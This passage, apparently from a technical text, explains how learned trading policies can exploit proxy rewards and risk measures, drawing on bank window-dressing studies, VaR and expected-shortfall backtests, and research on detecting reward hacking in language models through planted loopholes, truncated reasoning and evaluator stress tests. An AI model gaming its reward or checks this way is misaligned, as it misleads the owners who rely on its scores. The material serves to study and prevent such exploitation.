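A learned policy can learn to cut risk only on the reporting date if its state distinguishes that date from other days and its reward includes a penalty tied to it. Both conditions are necessary. If the reporting date is day 60 but the state has no information about the date, the policy has to treat day 60 like every other day, so a penalty applied only on day 60 discourages exposure in general.

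Removing the day number from the state may not be enough, because the policy can infer the date from other inputs. A futures contract that expires at the end of the quarter has a known remaining life, and overnight borrowing rates may move at quarter-end. A neural network with memory can count steps, and a trading system built on a language model can read the date in the news.

Window dressing can yield a net gain even when the signal for the reporting date is usually wrong. Suppose the signal appears on the reporting date and on n other days scattered through the quarter. Dropping a unit each time it appears gains 0.20 − 0.05 × (n + 1). This is positive for n up to 2, and at n = 2 the signal is wrong two times out of three.

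Designers also have good reasons to give a policy the date. A policy needs the time left until expiry to hedge an option well, and it needs the current time to sell a block of shares by the close. The hedging policies of François and colleagues received the time left as an input, and the price-manipulation policy of Tsaknaki and colleagues received the time.

Window dressing may be easier to learn than profitable trading. If the exposure has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 a year, its daily return has a standard deviation of about 0.32. A policy rewarded each day would need about 4,000 days, or 67 quarters, before an average daily gain of 0.01 was two standard errors above zero. The gain of 0.15 from dropping a unit on day 60 would reach that threshold after about 18 quarters. This calculation ignores the practical difficulties of training, but it suggests that the gain from window dressing would soon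 be distinguishable from noise.

### The end of the day and the end of the episode

A limit that a firm checks at the close of trading creates the same problem within a single day. In a 390-minute trading day, a policy can hold 100 units for 389 minutes and 20 units for the last minute. It then meets a closing limit of 20 units, although its average exposure was 99.8 units.

But the policy has to pay for a round trip every day. With the numbers above, holding 80 extra units would earn 0.8 a day and cost 3.2, so it would be worthwhile only if each extra unit earned more than 0.04 within the day. A closing limit therefore does little to restrain fast strategies in markets with low trading costs. The cap that Armstrong and colleagues derived for frequent risk checks doesn't cover this case, because their risk manager measures the position at every moment.

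The last step of a training episode is another known date. If the 60-day episode ends on the reporting date, the policy never has to buy its units back. Assuming half the round-trip cost falls on the sale, selling a unit costs 0.02 instead of 0.04, and the gain rises from 0.15 to 0.17. In a live account, the policy would have to buy the unit back the next morning, which would cost the other 0.02.

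Losses that arrive after the last step are also missing from the reward. Suppose a policy can sell 20 days of insurance for a premium of 1, which the simulator records at once. Expected payouts are 0.06 a day, or 1.20 in total, so the sale loses 0.20 on average. But if the policy sells on the last day, the episode includes only one day of payouts, and the average recorded profit is 0.94. Selling appears profitable whenever 16 or fewer days remain. A policy that knows the step number would learn to avoid selling this insurance early in the episode and to sell as much as possible near the end.

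The designer can subtract the expected remaining payouts from the final reward, continue the episode until every claim has expired, or end episodes at random. If each day has a 1 in 60 chance of being the last, a sale on any day has expected recorded payouts of about 1.03. Selling then loses about 0.03 in the simulator's accounting, which removes the incentive in this example, but a premium of 1.05 would restore it.

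If a designer makes the policy sell everything in the last step to prevent paper profits, they have to measure risk earlier in the episode, because a risk charge on the final position would always be zero.

### Banks at the end of the year

The best evidence that institutions respond to reporting dates comes from bank regulation. The Basel Committee's framework for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) requires extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Each bank is scored on 13 indicators of its size and activity relative to other large banks. A score of 130 to 229 basis points brings a surcharge of 1% of risk-weighted assets, and the surcharge rises by half a percentage point at 230, 330 and 430. The framework has measured most of the indicators only at the end of the financial year.

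These thresholds make small changes in score valuable for some banks. Suppose a bank has a score of 235 and holds 5% of the world's over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, which are contracts traded directly between two parties instead of on an exchange. The indicator for these derivatives measures their notional amount, the face value used to calculate payments, and has a weight of 6.67%, so it contributes about 33 points to the bank's score. Cutting the notional amount by 20% at year-end would lower the score to about 228 and the surcharge from 1.5% to 1%. If the bank had risk-weighted assets of €500 billion, it would need €2.5 billion less capital.

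Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used confidential quarterly data on 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. These banks account for about 97% of the world's notional OTC derivatives. The study measures window dressing as

[(Q3 − Q4) + (Q1 − Q4)] / [½ × (Q3 + Q1)],

where Q4 is activity at year-end, and Q3 and Q1 are activity at the quarter-ends before and after it.

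As printed, the formula doubles the fall. If activity drops from 100 to 90 and then returns to 100, it gives 20% instead of 10%. Naylor and colleagues describe the result as the proportional fall, and they interpret −100% as a bank more than doubling its activity. Both descriptions fit the formula without the doubling, so the printed version is probably a misprint. If they did use it, the percentages and euro amounts that follow are twice as large as they should be.

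After 2016, when the capital surcharges started to apply, year-end derivatives activity was on average 9% lower than in the neighbouring quarters. Other factors, such as holidays and other regulations, could also cause a fall, so Naylor and colleagues compared two groups of banks. The first group had 15 banks whose scores were usually up to 40 points below a threshold, which gave them a strong reason to cut. The other 55 banks were usually above a threshold or further away.

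Before 2016, both groups cut their activity by about 5% at year-end. By 2019, the first group's cuts had grown to more than 20%, while the second group's had hardly changed. With controls for size, capital, business model and country, banks just below a threshold increased their cuts by 8 percentage points more than the others did. Among banks with assets above €800 billion, the difference was 11 points.

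The 15 banks held €351 trillion of derivatives in 2022, and 8% of that is about €28 trillion. Naylor and colleagues round this to €30 trillion, or about 5% of global activity, and attribute roughly half of the observed year-end fall to the framework. Their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gives a range of 3% to 5%.

The comparison could exaggerate the effect, because it groups banks by their reported scores, which window dressing lowers. Banks that successfully aimed for a threshold were therefore more likely to count as just below one. But Naylor and colleagues argue that their estimate is too low, because banks sometimes moved closer to a threshold or further from it without changing groups. The year-by-year difference was statistically significant from 2017 to 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021.

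Other patterns in the data support their interpretation. Banks already subject to a higher national surcharge, for which the global score made no difference, tended to cut less. Banks just above a threshold also tended to cut less. Naylor and colleagues suggest that these banks expected supervisors to use their discretion to move them back up if their scores fell below it.

### Cutting only what counts

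Repurchase agreements, or repos, allow a more precise test because banks trade them daily. In a repo, one party sells a bond and agrees to buy it back soon after, which makes the deal a short-term loan secured by the bond. According to Naylor and colleagues, Bassi and colleagues found that EU banks' repo volumes fell by about 12.5% in the few days before a quarter-end, and by 25% at year-end.

Bassi and colleagues also compared six G-SIBs using individual transactions. In the last four days of the year, three banks close to a threshold significantly reduced the repos that appear on the balance sheet and so count towards the score, but maintained their volume of repos that don't appear there. The three banks further from a threshold maintained both kinds. A general shortage of year-end business would not easily explain why only the measured repos fell, but six banks are too few to rule out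 some other difference between the groups.

In their own quarterly data, Naylor and colleagues estimated that banks just below a threshold increased their year-end repo cuts by 13 percentage points more than the other banks did. They treat this result with caution because it was significant only at the 10% level. They suggest that quarterly data may be too coarse for repos because banks can change these positions at very short notice.

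*Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?* (Pliszka and Schlam, 2025), a study published by the German central bank, examined large international banks over eight years. G-SIBs cut the relevant exposures at year-end by about twice as much as other banks did, and increased them again by about twice as much at the start of the next year. The pattern was strongest among G-SIBs near a threshold or with a high surcharge. G-SIBs differ from other banks in many ways, so the difference between the two groups would be weak evidence of window-dressing on its own, but business models are a less likely explanation for a concentration near the thresholds.

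The cost of trading seems to matter too, as the condition in the 60-day example implies. In *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) found larger year-end reductions among banks with stronger incentives and among those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

Window dressing can shift costs to other banks because the scores are relative. When some banks cut their activity, those that don't get higher scores. Naylor and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2014 and 2020, year-end reductions lowered capital requirements for up to 13 EU banks and let three avoid G-SIB status.

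These studies show that the loophole exists and that banks run by people have very probably used it, but none of them involves a learned policy. A direct test in the 60-day market would take few resources. Half the policies would pay a charge based on day 60 and half a charge based on the average, and only half of each group would observe the day number. If the argument above is right, exposure should fall on day 60 only among policies that pay the day-60 charge and observe the day number. Retraining the policies with the measurement on day 40 should move the fall to day 40.

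### Averaging over more dates

Averaging works best when it covers every day. Suppose the policy trades for a year of 240 days, with an annual charge of 0.80 per unit, the same rate as before. The owner averages exposure over some number of equally spaced dates, and the policy can drop a unit on each of them.

| Dates in the average | Saved per date | Cost per date | Gain over the year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
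| 1 (year-end) | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 4 (quarter-ends) | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 12 (month-ends) | 0.067 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 240 (every day) | 0.0033 | 0.05 | None |

Quarter-end averaging leaves most of the incentive to cut risk only on reporting dates, and month-end averaging leaves some. The gain from doing so disappears when the average covers 16 dates a year. That number depends on trading costs and would be much higher for an asset that is very cheap to trade.

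Differences in bank reporting rules offer a partial test of daily averaging. The leverage ratio limits a bank's total exposure relative to its capital. EU banks could calculate it from quarter-end positions, while some other jurisdictions required daily averages. According to Naylor and colleagues, Aldasoro and colleagues found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. The two groups also differed in other ways, but daily averaging should produce this difference.

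For a learned policy, averaging usually takes little extra computation because the simulator already records the position at every step. It takes more when the risk measure is slow to calculate, as it can be for a large portfolio of options.

A charge based on average exposure does not depend on how a policy spreads that exposure over time. Over 60 days, holding 10 units every day gives the same average as holding 600 units on one day and none on the others. A policy that expects a large return on one day can therefore concentrate all its exposure there without increasing the charge. Charging for the average squared exposure would separate the two cases, since it is 100 for the steady position and 6,000 for the concentrated one. A cap on each day's exposure would also prevent the concentration.

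### Measuring on a secret day

Measuring risk on one random day per episode removes the incentive to cut risk only on reporting dates. It gives the correct charge on average and requires one risk calculation instead of 60. Most of the extra noise averages out over many thousands of training episodes.

The noise matters more in a single quarter. Suppose a policy holds 100 units on half the days and none on the others, for an average of 50. It always pays 10 under daily averaging, but either 0 or 20 if it is measured on one random day. A bank near a G-SIB threshold could get the wrong surcharge for the same reason. It would also need systems that can produce accurate figures for any day of the year, and these account for much of the cost of daily reporting.

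The measurement date must stay unpredictable until the end of the period. If the owner measures exactly once per quarter and the policy can see when it happens, each day without a measurement makes one more likely on each remaining day. Suppose day 45 has passed without a measurement. The measurement must then fall in the last 15 days, so dropping a unit until it has happened saves 0.20 for certain. The policy stays out for 8 days on average, which costs 0.12 including the round trip, so it gains 0.08. A quarter has a 25% chance of passing day 45 without a measurement, so the strategy is worth 0.02 per unit per quarter on average.

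The owner can remove this incentive by giving each day a 1 in 60 chance of being measured, regardless of what has happened before. Some quarters then have several measurements and others none, but every day is equally likely to be measured. In a simulator, the designer also has to keep the random draw out of the policy's state and change it from episode to episode, because a policy trained with the same random seed every time could memorise the measurement dates.

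### The Basel Committee's decision

In *Global systemically important banks* (2024), the Basel Committee proposed replacing year-end values with averages over the financial year. It considered averaging daily, month-end or quarter-end values and favoured daily averages as the default, arguing that they would remove any incentive for window dressing. Banks would still report once a year, sending the averages rather than every daily figure. Indicators that already count activity over the whole year, such as payments, would not change.

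In its proposal, the Committee recognised that daily averages could be burdensome, especially for less important banks. Some items are also hard to value every day, including Level 3 assets, which have no observable market price. The Committee therefore considered allowing less frequent averages for some banks or indicators, but warned that this could shift window dressing towards the indicators averaged less often. As the table above shows, cutting an indicator averaged at month-ends can remain profitable when cutting one averaged daily is not.

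Banks disputed the need for the change. GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three financial industry associations, replied that the proposal lacked robust evidence of window dressing. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large American banks, wrote that any temporary changes in the indicators had been minor. In *GSIB scores and window dressing*, it also questioned why regulators would abandon a long-standing, accepted practice.

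The first objection is partly persuasive, because the strongest result in Naylor and colleagues covers one indicator with a weight of 6.67%. If the hypothetical bank with 5% of the world's derivatives cuts them by an extra 8%, its score falls by less than three points. That is minor for most banks, but it can change the surcharge for a bank within three points of a threshold. The Forum's description of the changes can therefore be accurate for a typical bank while the framework assigns some banks the wrong surcharge.

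The Basel Committee still used data from the end of the 2024 financial year for its 2025 assessment. In May 2026, the Basel Committee (2026) was taking stock of its work on window dressing. On 16 October, it published final amendments to address window dressing in the framework, along with a consultation on a wider review of the methodology. The Committee's decisions have no legal force, so it relies on its members to implement the amendments.

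## Detecting and measuring the exploitation

A policy that risks rare, large losses usually has a good record, because the loss usually hasn't happened yet. Position A, which looks safe under a 99% VaR, loses on 0.8% of days. A policy that takes it every day should have about two losses beyond its VaR in a 250-day trading year, but it has a 13% chance of having none. Position B, the crash insurance that passes an ES limit, loses with probability 0.01%. A policy that sells it once a day has a 97.5% chance of a year without a loss. Its owner would have to wait about 120 years for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

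### Counting exceptions

Banks check a VaR model by counting exceptions, days on which the loss exceeds that day's VaR. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its one-day 99% VaR with its results over the last 250 trading days. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone. A multiplier in the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red zone. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model.

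According to figures in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, a correct model of a 1% loss stays in the green zone 89% of the time. Position A stays there about 95% of the time because it loses slightly less often than the test allows. The count also doesn't measure how large each loss is.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, turned the count into a statistical test. With N exceptions in T days, an expected rate p and an observed rate p̂ = N/T, the test statistic is

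2 × log[((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))^(T−N) × (p̂/p)^N].

Kupiec's proportion-of-failures statistic is zero when the observed rate of VaR exceptions equals the expected rate, and it grows as the two rates move apart in either direction. A value above 3.84 rejects the VaR model at the 5% significance level. For a 99% VaR model, two exceptions in 250 days give a value of 0.11.

Even for the errors it can detect, the test needs a lot of data. A common threshold for one year of data is eight exceptions. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's finding that this threshold gives only a 65% chance of catching a bank that passes off its 3% VaR as a 1% VaR. Two years of data raise that chance to about 90%.

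The formula is undefined when there are no exceptions, so Campbell suggests using a test that still works in that case, such as

z = √T × (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

A year without exceptions gives a z of −1.59, short of the −1.96 needed for significance, so it is weak evidence even that the VaR is too cautious.

Kupiec's test also doesn't depend on when exceptions occur. Four in a row count the same as four spread over the year, although the run may be much harder for a firm to survive. Other tests check whether an exception makes another more likely the next day. Position A would usually pass those too if its losses were independent.

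### Testing expected shortfall

*Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2014) proposed three ways to test ES against past results. Many people had thought this impossible because of a 2011 proof that ES is not elicitable, meaning that no scoring rule can rank forecasts of ES alone. The paper argued that elicitability matters for choosing between models, not for testing one.

Two of these compare the losses on exception days with the ES forecast for those days. Let Xₜ be the profit on day t, negative for a loss, and let Iₜ be 1 if the loss exceeds the VaR at level a and 0 otherwise. With N exceptions in T days,

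Z₁ = 1 + (1/N) × Σ XₜIₜ/ESₜ and Z₂ = 1 + [1/(T(1 − a))] × Σ XₜIₜ/ESₜ.

Z₁ and Z₂ both average zero if the forecasts are correct and become negative if the forecasts understate the risk. Z₁ divides by the actual number of exceptions, so it measures only their size. Z₂ divides by the expected number, so it responds to both size and frequency. The table assumes a 97.5% ES forecast of 10 every day. At that level, 250 days should contain 6.25 exceptions.

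| | Exceptions | Average loss on those days | Z₁ | Z₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to the forecast | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Losses twice as large | 6 | 20 | −1 | −0.92 |
| Losses twice as frequent | 12 | 10 | 0 | −0.92 |
| No losses beyond the VaR | 0 | None | Undefined | 1 |

Acerbi and Szekely found that fixed thresholds for Z₂ work for most of the distributions they tried. A value below −0.7 is significant at the 5% level, and one below −1.8 at the 0.01% level. With these thresholds, a firm needs to store only two numbers a day, the forecast ES and the size of any exception.

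The third test records where each day's result falls in the distribution that the model forecast for that day. It uses ordinary days as well as exceptions, but the firm has to store the whole forecast distribution.

In one simulation, Acerbi and Szekely kept the 97.5% VaR correct but made the tail heavier, so the true ES was 3.84 instead of the forecast 2.57. At a false-alarm rate of about 4%, Z₁ detected the error in 73% of samples, the third test in 63%, Z₂ in 29% and the Basel exception count in 25%. Z₁ is therefore a good test for a policy suspected of making its losses larger but not more frequent. When all losses were 14% larger than forecast, Z₂ detected the error in 47% of samples and the exception count in 39%.

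Z₂ also depends on the VaR forecast. As *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) explains, an incorrect VaR can therefore make a correct ES forecast fail the test, or an incorrect one pass. Acerbi and Szekely later designed a test that is less sensitive to the VaR and has a known direction of bias.

All these tests check whether a forecast was right, but positions A and B can exploit a risk measure even when the risk manager has calculated it correctly. Suppose a portfolio contains 1,000 claims of type B and has a correctly calculated ES of 4. In most years Z₂ looks normal. In a year with a crash, the loss of 990 drives Z₂ to about −39 and the test rejects the forecast, even though the forecast was correct and the loss has already revealed the position to the owner.

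### Profits that the risk model doesn't explain

The Basel rules also require two versions of each day's profit. Actual profit includes trades made during the day. Hypothetical profit is what the positions held at the previous close would have gained or lost if nobody had traded since. The bank counts exceptions under both and uses the higher number.

The actual version can expose a policy that cuts its positions just before the close. For the policy that holds 100 units all day and 20 at the close, the VaR covers 20 units, but the actual profit comes from 100. If each unit's daily return has a standard deviation of 0.32 and prices move only while the market is open, the loss exceeds the VaR on roughly 30% of days, or nearly 80 days a year. The hypothetical version shows nothing wrong. Neither version would expose a policy that cuts its risk only at quarter-end, because the daily VaR follows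 the policy's real position every day.

A second comparison can reveal risks that the model omits. The bank calculates the profit that its risk model would give for each day's market moves and compares it with the hypothetical profit over 250 days. A desk gets a green result if the rank correlation between the two series is above 0.80 and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions is below 0.09. If a policy has moved its risk into a factor that the model omits, that risk affects neither figure until the factor moves, at which point the two series should diverge.

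### Scores on measures left out of training

An owner who can run the policy in a simulator can check for exploitation before it causes losses. The simplest check is to score the policy on a *held-out measure*, one not used in its training.

The held-out measure needs a different blind spot from the proxy. Position A's VaR jumps from −1 at the 99% level to 200 at the 99.5% level, so a 99.5% VaR is enough to expose it. For claims of type B, raising the ES level from 97.5% to 99.5% turns the measured risk from negative to positive. A policy that looks safe at one level and dangerous at a slightly stricter one deserves a closer look, whatever its average profit.

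Several measures calculated from the same sample can still miss the same loss, as when 10,000 simulated outcomes contain none of B's crashes. The developer can solve this by simulating crashes 100 times as often as the model predicts and giving each one about a hundredth of the usual weight. The weighted average still estimates the same quantity, but 10,000 outcomes now contain about 100 crashes. This only works for types of crash that are already included in the model.

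The owner can stress-test the positions without estimating probabilities, by listing some severe market moves and calculating what the policy would lose in each. The earlier calculation of the borrowing-capped hedge's losses at share prices of 90 and 80 is a small stress test. The owner has to choose moves that are severe enough, which UBS failed to do.

A stress test also has to let the policy keep trading, because freezing the position hides most of the risk of a policy that buys as prices fall. Lo's imaginary fund increased its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013 as the price fell by $3.75. A test that froze the first position and lowered the price by $7.50 would show a loss of about $44,000. If the fund instead bought as before during the first half of that fall and then stopped, it would lose about $124,000 in the second half alone.

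### Closing the loophole

An evaluator who suspects a particular blind spot can remove it and recalculate the score. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, used this idea to label reward hacking in language models. They planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. One loophole put the correct answer in the question, disguised as a problem number. Another made the marking program accept any negative number. A response counted as hacking if it earned the reward with the loophole present but failed without it. For the planted answers, they used a stricter test, replacing the correct answer with a wrong one and checking whether the model then failed.

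None of these tests involved trading, but the procedure suits a trading simulator well because the developer can replay the same prices and change only the loophole. The earnings-news rule stopped making money once the backtest used real publication times and the next opening price. In the simulator of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the price manipulation is no longer profitable when permanent impact is linear.

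Closing a loophole can make trading more expensive for every policy, so the policy's score will often fall even if it wasn't exploiting the loophole. The comparison therefore needs to include the base policy. For instance, removing the 1% cap on monthly losses lowers Holder's score by 0.1 points and Seller's by 1.1, which puts Seller behind Holder instead of ahead.

The developer can also retrain a policy from scratch with the loophole closed. This tests whether training would find an equally profitable policy without the loophole, whereas rescoring tests whether the existing policy depends on it. The new policy may differ from the old one for many other reasons, including luck, so the developer needs several training runs with the loophole open and several with it closed to isolate the loophole's effect.

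Both tests require knowing where the loophole might be. Wang and colleagues developed a method called TRACE to look for unknown loopholes. It cuts a model's written reasoning short at various points, forces an answer and records how early the model can earn the reward. Earning the reward early suggests a shortcut. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found) and has a maximum of 1. In one test on mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a larger language model that read the reasoning. On code, the scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1, respectively.

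Such a test might help detect a language model that picks shares and then invents reasons for its choice, as Sun and colleagues suspected their model did. However, Wang and colleagues warn that a model relies less on its written reasoning when it can guess from a short list of answers. An honest trading model that chooses only between buy, sell and hold might therefore also settle on an answer early.

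### Moving the calendar

A trained policy that cuts its risk only on reporting dates should cut it on the wrong days when given a false calendar. In the 60-day market, the developer can add 20 to the day number that the policy receives, restarting at 1 after 60, and leave the prices and the real reporting date unchanged. The window-dressing policy then cuts from 100 units to 20 on real day 40 and holds 100 on day 60, the real reporting date. Its measured score falls from 52 to 36, while the steady policy still scores 40.

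Hiding the date is a similar test. The developer replaces the day number with a random one between 1 and 60, so the input stays within the range used in training. If the cut on day 60 disappears, the policy was relying on the day number. If it remains, the policy may be getting the date from another input, such as a contract's remaining life, and the developer can scramble the other inputs one at a time to find out which.

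These tests show that the date causes the cut in positions, but not whether the cut is harmful. A policy might reduce its positions at quarter-end because markets are thin then, and it would also follow the false calendar. Recalculating the policy's result with a charge on average exposure separates harmful cuts from harmless ones.

An owner who cannot change the policy's inputs can still compare the policy's exposure on reporting dates with its exposure on the surrounding days, much as the studies of banks did. Daily records make this comparison much more precise than quarterly records do.

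### Measuring the gap

The tests so far give a yes or no. To measure how much of an improvement is real, an owner can compare the policy with a base policy on both the proxy P and the true reward R:

proxy gain = J(π, P) − J(base, P)

true gain = J(π, R) − J(base, R)

gap = proxy gain − true gain.

A positive gap means that the proxy overstates the improvement. The policy is still better than the base policy if the true gain is also positive, but worse if the true gain is negative, as Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking requires. The subtraction requires both rewards to have the same units. If they don't, as can happen when the proxy is a Sharpe ratio, the owner could divide each gain by the standard deviation of the corresponding reward across many periods under the base policy.

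This example uses the flat trading fee from the section on costs, with the same share, price forecast and square-root impact. The base policy trades 1,000 shares, or 0.1% of daily volume, and training gradually increases the order size.

| Order as a share of daily volume | Profit in the simulator | Estimated true profit | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (base policy) | $100 | $129 | $0 |
| 0.35% | $350 | $235 | $144 |
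| 0.8% | $800 | −$7 | $836 |
| 2% | $2,000 | −$2,351 | $4,380 |
| 10% | $10,000 | −$51,004 | $61,033 |

A developer who plotted the two profits over training would see them rise together until the order reached about 0.35% of daily volume, and then diverge. The gap is already $144 at that point, so the developer would have some warning before the policy starts to do harm.

A held-out measure must stand in for the true profit, and both it and the proxy are noisy. If both fall, training has probably broken down. If the proxy rises while the held-out measure falls, the policy may be exploiting the proxy or overfitting its training prices. Two more scores help to tell these apart. Overfitting should worsen the proxy score on new prices, while exploitation should worsen the held-out measure even on the training prices, where the policy's predictions still look good.

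A developer who uses a held-out measure to choose which version of the policy to keep, such as the one from just before the curves diverge, makes that measure part of the optimisation. The chosen version's score on it will then be slightly too favourable, so an unbiased estimate needs fresh data or another measure.

The gaps from separate changes to a policy also add up to its total gap, which helps to locate a fault. The earlier policy improved on Holder by 0.5% a month and then added a small insurance sale. Its proxy gain over Holder is 0.63 points a month and its true gain is 0.4, so the gap is 0.23. The improvement alone has a gap of −0.05, because the capped proxy undervalues it slightly. The insurance sale has a gap of 0.28, so it accounts for all of the positive gap.

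### Evaluator stress tests

Measuring the gap requires some estimate of the true reward. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, July 2025; revised and retitled January 2026) instead examines what a high score depends on. Its test makes controlled changes and checks how the score responds. Some changes affect only features that a system could exploit, such as a text's formatting or a bug in simulated physics, while others affect the substance. A separate audit checks that the changes preserve the meaning they are supposed to preserve. The test flags a high score that depends mainly on the exploitable features.

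Shihab and colleagues compared the results with labels from human annotators.

| | Reinforcement learning | Language-model alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | 15 environments, 5 algorithms | 4 tasks, 2 model sizes, 2 training methods, 2 judges |
| Labelled cases | 2,156 episodes | 1,200 responses |
| Precision | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| Recall | 81.7% | 78.6% |

These figures cover reinforcement learning and language models in general and include no separate result for trading. Shihab and colleagues found that tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores worked in both domains without modification, but that each domain needed its own set of changes.

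For a trading policy, one change would be to split an order into many pieces over the same period. The true cost should change little, so if the simulator charges much less, it is probably pricing each piece as a new order. Doubling the loss in a crash tests for the opposite fault, where the score stays the same when it should get worse. The VaR of position A, for example, would not change. A developer can run both checks on the proxy before training.

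### Good policies that look suspicious

A detector that flags every unusual policy would also flag good ones. Wang and colleagues tracked how far their models moved from the base policy during training, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance grew similarly for a model that learned to hack and for one trained without a loophole, so it did not indicate hacking in that experiment.

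The hedging policy that François and colleagues trained at the 95% ES level is a financial example. Its departures from the delta hedge reduced risk, although they look risky when tested alone.

Held-out measures can mislead in the same way. An owner who wants growth and accepts some volatility may prefer a policy that scores worse on expected shortfall (ES). Using more measures also produces more false alarms. If ten independent measures each have a 5% false-alarm rate, a sound policy has about a 40% chance of failing at least one.

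False alarms matter most when hacking is rare. If half of the reinforcement-learning episodes labelled for Shihab and colleagues involved hacking, their test's precision and recall imply that it also flags about 23% of episodes without hacking. If only one trading policy in 20 exploits its proxy, and the test performs equally well on trading, just 16% of its alarms would be correct, and an owner who discarded every flagged policy would mostly discard sound ones. The owner can clear many of these sound policies with little effort by closing the suspected loophole and comparing each flagged policy with the base policy again.

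## Preventing the exploitation

An owner who knows about a loophole can often close it directly. An expected-utility limit curbs the sale of crash claims, and the manipulation-proof measure removes the reward for gambling after a loss. Training on driftless prices stops a hedging policy from betting on a rising market, and averaging exposure over every day removes the benefit of window dressing. Other methods are meant to work even when the owner does not know about the loophole, but most of the experiments on them come from outside finance.

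### A penalty for leaving the base policy

A proxy tends to work for ordinary behaviour and fail for behaviour that its designer never pictured. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore let a policy pursue the proxy but charge it for doing things that the base policy rarely does. Write μ(s, a) for the share of time a policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted. The distance between a policy π and the base policy is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence,

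χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_base(s, a) − 1,

which is zero when the two behave identically. If π does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then

[J(π, R) − J(base, R)] / σ(R) ≥ (1/r) × {[J(π, P) − J(base, P)] / σ(P) − √((1 − r²)χ²)},

where r is the correlation between the proxy P and the true reward R under the base policy. The left side is the true improvement. The right side is the proxy improvement minus an amount that grows with the distance from the base policy and shrinks as r approaches 1. Training can therefore maximise

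J(π, P) − λ√χ², with λ = σ(P)√(1 − r²).

Any policy that makes the right side of the bound positive achieves a higher true reward than the base policy, but the theorem does not guarantee that such a policy exists.

The two-outcome market from the section on hedging illustrates this. A share at 100 rises to 110 with probability 0.6 or falls to 90. A bank has sold ten calls on the share, so a perfect hedge is five shares. Its desk usually holds five but sometimes ends up with four or six. The proxy is average profit, and the true reward subtracts 1% of the average squared result from that because the owner dislikes large swings.

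| Shares held | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often the desk holds them | 10% | 80% | 10% | Never |
| Proxy | −2 | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| True reward | −3 | 0 | 1 | −80 |

With the desk as the base policy, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.91. A policy that maximises the proxy and may hold up to 15 shares will hold 15, for a true reward of −80. The penalty rules this out because the desk never holds 15 shares, so the divergence would be infinite. The best policy under the penalty always holds six shares. Its χ² is 9 and λ is 0.37, so the penalty is about 1.1, against a proxy gain of 2. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 1.09, and the true reward actually rises by 1.2, from −0.2 to 1.

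The desk's small mistakes made this improvement possible. If it had always held exactly five shares, the penalty would have ruled out holding six as firmly as holding 15.

### Why penalise positions as well as trades

Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares only the probabilities of actions, so it can miss small changes that add up. Suppose a base policy buys or sells one share each day with equal probability, and a learned policy buys with probability 0.6. The χ² divergence between their daily choices is only 0.04. After 60 days, the learned policy holds 12 more shares on average than the base policy, and the divergence between the two distributions of positions is 9.5.

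Laidlaw and colleagues found the same problem in their insulin simulator. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy took similar actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. They also proved that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a true improvement in general.

The χ² divergence is also more sensitive to rare behaviour than the usual Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies. If a policy always does something that the base policy does once in 10,000 steps, the KL divergence is 9.2, while √χ² is about 100.

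The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 9.2 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
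| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | Not tried |

For a chatbot that gives one response at a time, penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising states and actions together, so the last column compares only KL with χ². The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in all four settings. In traffic and glucose, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator.

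These results somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because they use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. An owner who could measure the true reward that freely would have less need for a proxy.

### A base policy that already sells tail risk

The guarantee is only as good as the base policy. Suppose a desk hedges perfectly but on half of its days also takes position A, which has a 0.8% chance of losing 200. Under a proxy that caps losses at 10, A appears to earn an average of 0.912 a day, when it actually loses an average of 0.608.

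If the desk's record contains these losses at their true frequency, and each day's outcome counts as part of the state, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.82. Taking A every day would raise the proxy by 0.456 but incur a larger penalty of 0.473. Taking A less often would lower the proxy and also incur a penalty. The policy therefore copies the desk and keeps losing an average of 0.304 a day.

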